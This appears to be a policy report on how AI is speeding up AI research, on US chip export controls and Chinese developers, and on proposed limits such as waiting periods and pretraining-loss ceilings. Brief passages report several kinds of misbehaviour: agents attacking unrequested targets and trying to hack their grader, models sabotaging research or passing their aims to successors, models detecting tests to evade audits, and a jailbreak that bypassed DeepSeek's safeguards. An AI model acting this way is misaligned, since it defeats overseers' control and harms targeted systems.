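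Much of the disagreement may be about how to count the effect of the extra chips. Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR credits this effect to AI because Anthropic would not have wanted the chips without AI. That is sensible for METR's question of how much AI is speeding up research. But a regulator can withhold the chips even if AI is the reason a company wants them, so Tadepalli's way of counting is better for regulators, whatever the exact split.

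### OpenAI's pretraining data

The other recent evidence from inside a developer comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal for limits based on loss. OpenAI had tested them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training.

METR fitted two straight lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity had been falling by about 2 per cent a year and then fell by about 14 per cent a year.

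The ratio is so large partly because loss improved so slowly in the first period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Pretraining loss doesn't measure those gains, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole sped up sevenfold.

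Capability indexes show no matching break for OpenAI. On 5 December, METR offered a possible reason in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. If the newer models gained less from long reasoning than their predecessors did, their test scores would show only part of the benefit of better pretraining.

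The break may also have a fairly ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman described Spud, an OpenAI model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, OpenAI could have made a few quick increases in scale with chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. The user gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

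There could also be a measurement problem. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. But the change came long before 2026, so it would affect the slow early trend more than the recent fall.

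According to gw, the sudden improvement at OpenAI came from compute and delayed human research, and needed little AI assistance. That would make it a different event from the one METR studied at Anthropic, which training compute did not cause. The two cases should not count as independent confirmation that AI is speeding up research everywhere. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

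### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

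Both conditions are debatable. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic, and a faster baseline would make the recent pace less than double. The second condition treats AI and compute as competing explanations, but in Tadepalli's model AI causes the growth in research compute.

In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had passed two. METR calculated from one of the private version's figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic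 risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, wrote on 6 November that it looked as if the company already had. In its amended share filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy counts an expected doubling, Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without accepting METR's view that the doubling had probably happened.

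### From a doubling to an explosion

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if the pace of research doubled over the past 12 months and each further doubling takes the same amount of progress, the next doubling would take 6 months, the one after that 3 months, and all the later ones together another 3, so they would all happen within a year. This example depends on each doubling being no harder than the last. Models in which ideas get harder to find give a much slower result.

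O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that faster engineers do not make experiments finish sooner. AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but running it still takes cluster time, power and clean data. On this view, faster programming leaves researchers waiting for chips instead of programmers. O'Shei would take a runaway loop more seriously if faster work still produced new model designs after the easy optimisations had been made.

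*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and did not expect a serious shortage of compute for experiments in that time. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Tadepalli thinks METR is right, but only because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. If so, O'Shei's limit is real, and Anthropic is avoiding it by paying for more compute.

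### What follows for a limit on research compute

METR's finding about bottlenecks is therefore a poor argument against a limit. A forecast that Anthropic will not run short of chips depends on the company remaining free to get more, and a cap would remove that freedom.

The effect is uncertain but not trivial. If the pace doubled and compute accounted for 36 per cent of the gain, Anthropic would have reached about 1.6 times its old pace without the extra research compute. If extra chips were scarce enough to reduce compute's share to 16 per cent, it would have reached about 1.8 times. A rule that only stopped research compute from growing faster than before would therefore have left most of the acceleration in place. Cutting research compute to a quarter of its current level would do far more, leaving 43 to 60 per cent of the current pace under the range of elasticities used earlier. A doubled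 pace would then fall to between 0.9 and 1.2 times the old one.

All of this depends on Anthropic, which is unusual. Its spending on compute has been growing faster than OpenAI's, its models may have sped up late because they started late, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers. A developer with less money for chips might already be waiting for experiments to finish, in which case a cap would slow it more. Before relying on either figure, a regulator should ask several companies how much research compute they used each month before and after October 2025. Developers can get that number from their own records, and the regulator could use it to test Tadepalli's explanation without asking them to reveal which methods worked.

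## A natural experiment: US chip controls and Chinese developers

American export controls are the largest real-world test of whether denying AI developers chips slows them down. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted what Chinese companies can buy, while American companies have bought as many advanced chips as they could find and afford. The experiment is untidy because the US government kept changing the rules, Chinese companies found ways around them, and by 2026 the Chinese government was limiting imports too.

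### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issues the controls and grants licences. Its October 2022 rules covered chips that were very fast and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, which it could legally sell in China. New rules in November 2023 kept the China-wide licensing requirement and aimed to close such loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed a much slower chip, the H20, for Chinese customers.

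In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Exporters were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*), but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on the chips made for China also kept changing. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and let Nvidia resume them three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The H200 is as fast as the H100, with more memory, and more than six times as fast as the H20.

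The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, has officials review applications to export chips to China case by case if the chip falls below two limits, one on memory speed and one on total processing performance (TPP). Officials previously presumed that they would refuse these applications. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The TPP limit is 21,000, and an H100 or H200 scores about 16,000. An American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of the shipments of that chip to American users.

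Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government requires its own import licences and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. That many H200s would provide about 6 per cent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. For part of 2026, Chinese companies went without chips that the US government was willing in principle to let them buy.

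### The rules now in force

Export law covered the sale of chips much better than their use, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent it in another country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The administration acted on its own with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

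An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. Officials will again judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

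Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, in one data centre or a group of linked ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model of December 2024, which 750 chips could supply in about five months. The threshold therefore excludes anything near today's largest training runs but allows a run of V3's size. It may also allow experiments, since a company could rent smaller amounts from several unlinked data centres.

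Exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies based in the United States can import chips into these countries without a licence if their suppliers report the transactions. The rule therefore favours American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft over local data-centre companies, as well as over Chinese AI developers.

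How strictly officials will apply these controls is uncertain. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The bureau must enforce the rule but has recently been under pressure to approve exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pushed staff to speed up H200 licences.

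### How much compute Chinese developers have

The United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 per cent, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers put China's share at about 15 per cent. The survey covered only a small part of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have had good reason not to disclose their chips. Such shares are also based on where chips are located, so chips rented to ByteDance in a Malaysian data centre do not add to China's share.

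Chinese factories are adding chips, but American suppliers are adding far more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, measured in TPP. The figures are based on plans rather than finished chips, and they exclude other Chinese designers and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Huawei's output could also grow while its percentage falls. If Nvidia's output tripled, a drop from 4 to 2 per cent would still mean that Huawei produced 50 per cent more.

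James reports that domestic chips have nevertheless taken over the Chinese market. The two findings are consistent, since a supplier can easily dominate a market that its main competitor can barely enter. Anthropic expects Chinese production to stay low because Chinese factories lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and cannot make advanced memory chips in large numbers.

Smuggling has added an unknown number of chips to China's supply. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the estimate is little more than an informed guess. Criminal cases give firmer numbers for single schemes. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting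 servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, the alleged scheme involved about 70,000 chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a larger but less clear case, in which the company Megaspeed made chip deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. Some of those chips may have ended up in China.

Renting was the more open way to get chips. The Financial Times, as cited by Anthropic, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres on American chips they could not have bought in China. No published figure covers all the chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle and rent, so estimates of the total are rough. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's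 AI sector. The ratio under the actual policy is presumably lower.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures the lag as the time between an American model first reaching a given score on its capabilities index and a Chinese model first matching it. In January 2026 it estimated that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Anthropic said in May that American models were at least several months ahead and called such estimates uncertain.

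Both figures probably understate the gap between the laboratories. They compare released models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released. A model trained on a competitor's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on new work.

Still, Chinese developers did not fall years behind, although they had perhaps a fifth of American companies' computing power. A simple formula suggests why the lag could be short. Suppose that both countries use the same methods, efficiency improves g-fold a year, and training runs grow c-fold a year. A developer whose leading rival has k times as much compute will then match the rival's present models after ln(k) ÷ ln(g × c) years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and training runs grow fourfold, a fivefold disadvantage in compute produces a lag of about six months.

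That is close to the seven months Epoch AI measured, but the agreement may be luck, because the fivefold ratio is a rough guess based on where the chips are located. The formula still shows why a large difference in chips can produce a fairly small difference in time. When the whole field moves quickly, even a developer far behind in compute soon reaches the leader's earlier level.

### What scarcity did to Chinese research

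Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been a problem for the company, but the embargo on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next generation. If other Chinese developers also put customers first, the controls cut into Chinese research more than their effect on total compute would suggest.

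DeepSeek's report on V3 contains the clearest sign that the controls changed engineering. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage data movement, and arranged the calculations so that chips could keep working while they waited for one another. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open American model of the same year.

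DeepSeek noted that V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI or MiniMax, the whole project would have used roughly $25 million to $58 million of compute. That is still a very small budget for a model of V3's quality.

However, scarcity was only one reason to economise, since every developer wants cheaper models and American companies with plenty of chips were also making theirs cheaper. There is a good case that the controls led DeepSeek to engineer around slow links between chips, but a weaker one that they caused its efficiency gains in general. Anthropic argues that such improvements cannot replace chips, because companies need compute to find them and benefit more from them when they have more compute. Barnett's study of 36 training methods supports the second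 claim better than the first, since half of the methods took very little compute to discover.

*Open release* is harder to attribute to the controls. The best openly released models are now Chinese, and a shortage of chips could help explain why. A company that cannot serve many customers gives up little revenue by letting people run its model on their own hardware, and it gains users and a reputation. But Liang described openness as a way to attract talented researchers, which would be a reason to release models with or without an embargo. Anthropic also reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves although chips were still scarce, which would be odd if scarcity had been the main cause of openness.

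Anthropic attributes China's small lag mostly to *distillation*, training a model on a rival's outputs. According to *2028*, Chinese companies create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of extracting exchanges from Claude: about 150,000 by DeepSeek, whose models are the best known, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. Even if each of DeepSeek's exchanges contained 2,000 words, they would total 300 million words, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion word fragments. A small set of very good examples can teach a model a particular skill, such as using software tools, but this set was too small to replace pretraining. Anthropic's counts include only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

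Distillation would also make sense without an embargo. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who calls it a shortcut that saves companies from building their own data. Skipping that work saves time and money even for a company with all the chips it wants. Chip controls therefore do little about distillation directly, though Anthropic argues that a company needs a minimum amount of compute to distil well, so a much lower limit on compute might hinder it.

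### The dispute over an American lead

Anthropic argues for tighter controls on the grounds that compute is the most important input to AI and democracies have far more of it. In its view, China stays close only because its companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. Anthropic argues that if governments close those channels in time, the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028. The lead might then keep growing, because AI systems are taking over more of the research, and a country with more chips can run more of these systems.

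Anthropic does not publish a calculation for the range of 12 to 24 months. Applying the formula above to the elevenfold advantage that Anthropic cites for tightened rules gives some idea of what that range would require.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lead if training runs grow fourfold a year | Lead if training runs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 26 months |
| 6-fold | 9 months | 16 months |
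| 10-fold | 8 months | 12 months |

If training runs keep growing as fast as they have, more chips alone would produce a lead only at the bottom of Anthropic's range, and in two cases below it. A lead of 24 months, with sixfold gains in efficiency, would require 576 times as much compute. If training runs have stopped growing, Anthropic's range looks about right. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that growth has slowed, at least at Anthropic. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods immediately. The lead would be longer if American companies could keep their methods secret and stop distillation, which is why Anthropic treats access to models as seriously as access to chips.

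Anthropic is an interested party, because Chinese companies sell cheaper competitors to Claude. Nvidia has the opposite interest, although it has promised to invest in Anthropic. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 per cent and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. On this view, the United States keeps more influence if the world's developers, including Chinese ones, build on American hardware. The Trump administration made a similar argument when it allowed H200 sales. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

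Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to lead, but their paper is mainly about building data centres faster and much less about denying chips. They modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that how quickly it starts running matters more than electricity prices or taxes. A year's delay costs an American project about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. They want a coalition of democracies to share energy, money and supply chains, and they explicitly aim for a relative advantage without an overall acceleration.

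The model is useful for deciding where to build, but it does not show that a coalition would stay ahead of China, which is not one of the ten countries. Its top-ranked country, the United Arab Emirates, is not a democracy. The November rule also complicates the plan, because companies in Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, now need licences for chips that American companies can take there without them.

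The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, argues against the whole approach on the grounds that the controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals, and spurred Chinese companies to rebuild the entire supply chain at home. It predicts that China's chip shortage will ease as domestic production grows. The most dangerous part, it argues, is the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage. If Beijing thought that American companies were about to build it with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. Players in the Intelligence Rising games behaved in much the same way.

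Anthropic and the Cairo Review disagree about facts as well as policy. The Cairo Review essay describes China's leading developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the army. Anthropic says that the army already buys commercial models and has used DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both can be true if the army uses models that civilian companies sell to the public, in which case the companies' civilian status offers little reassurance.

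They also disagree about whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Anthropic points out that Beijing's main programmes for domestic chips began years before 2022, and quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow those programmes down. But Beijing rationed the H200 in 2026, which suggests it thinks imports can hurt its own chipmakers. On the evidence so far, the controls have probably brought Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had, but these companies still lack the machines to catch up with Nvidia.

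China's official position is that the controls are illegitimate. The foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Anthropic thinks officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy, since Chinese company executives say the opposite. Chinese officials do have that motive, but the ministries' November statements were about harm to Chinese companies, and futile controls would do little harm.

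### Whether the lead has made AI safer

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview is a fairly good example of a company using its lead for caution. In April 2026 it gave the model, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, only to selected partners. Anthropic's lead gave defenders some time, and the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had already released an equally capable open model, attackers would have had the same capabilities and the restricted release would have been pointless.

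This caution was about releasing a model. There is less evidence that American companies have slowed their research because they are ahead. METR thinks that Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled during the same period. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. In the hopeful scenario in *2028*, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", so nobody is using it to slow down. Amodei's later plan for pacing would use some of the lead, but American companies also compete with one another, and a lead over China gives Anthropic no room to fall behind OpenAI or Google.

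Anthropic also argues that AI is safer if American companies build it first. It cites a finding by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. These weaknesses are serious, but they concern misuse by customers and provide little evidence about whether a company could control a much more capable system.

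The controls may also make Chinese developers' safety practices worse. Safety testing uses chips and staff, so a company that can barely serve its customers has a reason to cut it. If scarcity encouraged open release, it encouraged a practice that Anthropic considers dangerous, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall it. The Cairo Review, by contrast, recommends openness because it lets outsiders see how capable the models are. No one seems to have measured whether Chinese developers test less when they have fewer chips, although comparing companies with and without access to data centres abroad would be a start.

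### Cooperation with China

The Cairo Review's most serious criticism is that the controls prevent an international agreement on AI safety, which cannot work without China. It cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Anthropic replies that talks go best when the United States has a large advantage, because China then has more reason to make a deal.

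A small test came in November 2026, when the administration issued its rule on remote access just as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen (The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026). A month earlier it had ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI, which Beijing also condemned (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The meeting went ahead anyway on 19 November. The two leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026) and to keep their trade truce. They also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump,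 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

So some cooperation is still possible after new controls, contrary to what critics sometimes say. But these agreements required little of either side. As reported, neither agreement limits how fast a company develops AI or how much compute it uses, and a deal that did would need far more trust. Shenzhen also offers little support for Anthropic's theory that an American lead produces concessions, since China made no recorded offer that it would have wanted to withhold from an equal. The United States could still give up the controls in a later negotiation in return for Chinese limits, but that offer would become less useful as China's own chip production grew.

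### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe how China would have developed AI if it could have bought any chip, and comparing China before and after the controls began in October 2022 is a poor substitute. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and American companies then began spending on chips at a rate nobody had planned for. The American share of world compute would therefore have risen sharply even without the controls.

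Other countries are a poor comparison group, but Europe shows that unrestricted access to chips is not enough to secure a large share of compute. European companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, yet the European Union hosts less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, well below the estimate for China. Developers also need money, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. Z.ai, whose yearly research compute cost about 4 per cent of OpenAI's, could not have afforded a frontier developer's supply even without controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are much richer, so the controls probably hold them back more.

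The lag formula gives a sense of scale, but using it requires guessing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought. The figures below again assume sixfold gains in efficiency and fourfold growth in training runs.

| Chinese compute without controls, relative to American | Lag without controls | Months the controls added to a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 7 |
| Half | 2.6 months | 4.4 |
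| A quarter | 5.2 months | 1.8 |

On these guesses, the controls account for between two months of the lag and all of it, depending almost entirely on a number that nobody knows. In Gan's model, which starts from different assumptions, halving the growth of a follower's research capacity delays the follower by 1.3 months, near the bottom of that range. None of these estimates includes the methods that Chinese developers may have found because of scarcity, which would make the true effect smaller.

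The policy reversals were too short to offer a cleaner test, even though companies did not choose their timing. The halt to H20 sales lasted three months, less time than it takes to develop a model, and the H20 was mainly useful for running models that companies had already trained. The licences of January 2026 had little effect until August, partly for reasons on the Chinese side.

The rule on remote access could be more informative. It threatens to take away compute that Chinese companies already use, on a known date, and it affects companies that rent chips abroad, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, more than those that rely on chips in China. If the models of companies that rent abroad fall behind the others in the year after February 2027, the loss of rented chips would be a likely cause. The comparison will fail if officials grant most of the licences, so researchers will need to know how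 many were granted and to which companies.

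## Projections: what proposed limits on self-improvement would do

Chip controls have a four-year record, but no government has limited how fast companies use AI to improve AI. In late 2026 several people, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed ways to do so. The argument for each plan depends on a projection of how much time it would gain. Different plans would limit when a company may use a new model, how well a model may predict text, how much compute goes to research, or how large a training run any country may allow.

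Many employees of the companies wanted such limits before their leaders proposed any. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

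He thinks that an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Readers can judge his proposals and everyone else's by whether they would provide that time.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next one

Amodei wants the law to distinguish the routine coding that AI has done for years from a model building its own successor. In the passage that Häggström reproduces, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days only for significantly more capable models, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days.

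The delay is shorter than the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes research m times as fast, the work a company does during a wait of w days would have taken w/m days with the new model, so the company loses w − w/m days. For example, it loses 7 days if it waits 14 days for a model that doubles the pace of research. The table shows the total loss over six generations of models.

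| Wait after each model | Each new model makes research 20% faster | Each new model doubles the pace | No research happens during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 42 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 180 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 540 days |

Häggström's estimate is the 84 days in the top right corner. He assumed six generations and no progress during each wait, intending to be generous to Amodei. Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day wait, 126 days, falls between the first two columns. Research would continue during a wait, and only a 90-day wait in which it stopped completely would gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

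The wait may still have benefits besides slowing research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's safety and security teams can use a new model from the start, so for two weeks they have a better research assistant than their colleagues who work on capabilities. The teams can also check whether the model is trustworthy before it works on its successor. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a much longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow research and postpone the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage the research or to train the next model to share its own aims.

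A legal waiting period would also need a definition of "significantly greater capabilities". Without one, a company could train a series of slightly better models, none of which triggered the wait. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full waiting period would prevent this.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay happens only once, but it probably slows Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does, because a new generation can't exist until it is pretrained. Anthropic says that no incident caused the delay and that it will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress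 by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve.

The waiting period is one of five principles Amodei wants in federal law. All five would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a model's release or further training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies also could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match. Parekh's summary does not specify those levels, so this rule could be much stricter than the waiting period or have no effect.

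### A ceiling on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limiting what a model has learned instead of when a company may use it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He thinks surprising new abilities mainly emerge as models get better at prediction, so pretraining loss should provide warning of them no matter how much of the research AI does.

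In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become better at noticing tests and harder to audit. He therefore wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading models' written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit.

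A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of two, but nobody has shown that anything special happens there. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that no one in the past predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The time it would take to cross Pachocki's window also depends heavily on how fast loss is falling. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's models before 2026, loss would take about 11 months to fall by 0.02, but at the rate since February it would take about seven weeks. If developers agreed on limits spaced 0.02 apart, they could reach the next limit before they had finished negotiating about the previous one.

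One clear advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that a company cannot get around the limit by training more efficiently.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out with his figures:

- Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
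- Companies could evade the limit at almost no cost, because some changes in training make loss worse without making the model weaker.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

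Caputo (2025) anticipated the reinforcement-learning problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, which warned that laws written around larger pretraining runs would fit badly once companies found other ways to improve their models. Pachocki lists the problem among the weaknesses of his own proposal, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a link to tests that people could act on, and uncertainty about how low loss can go.

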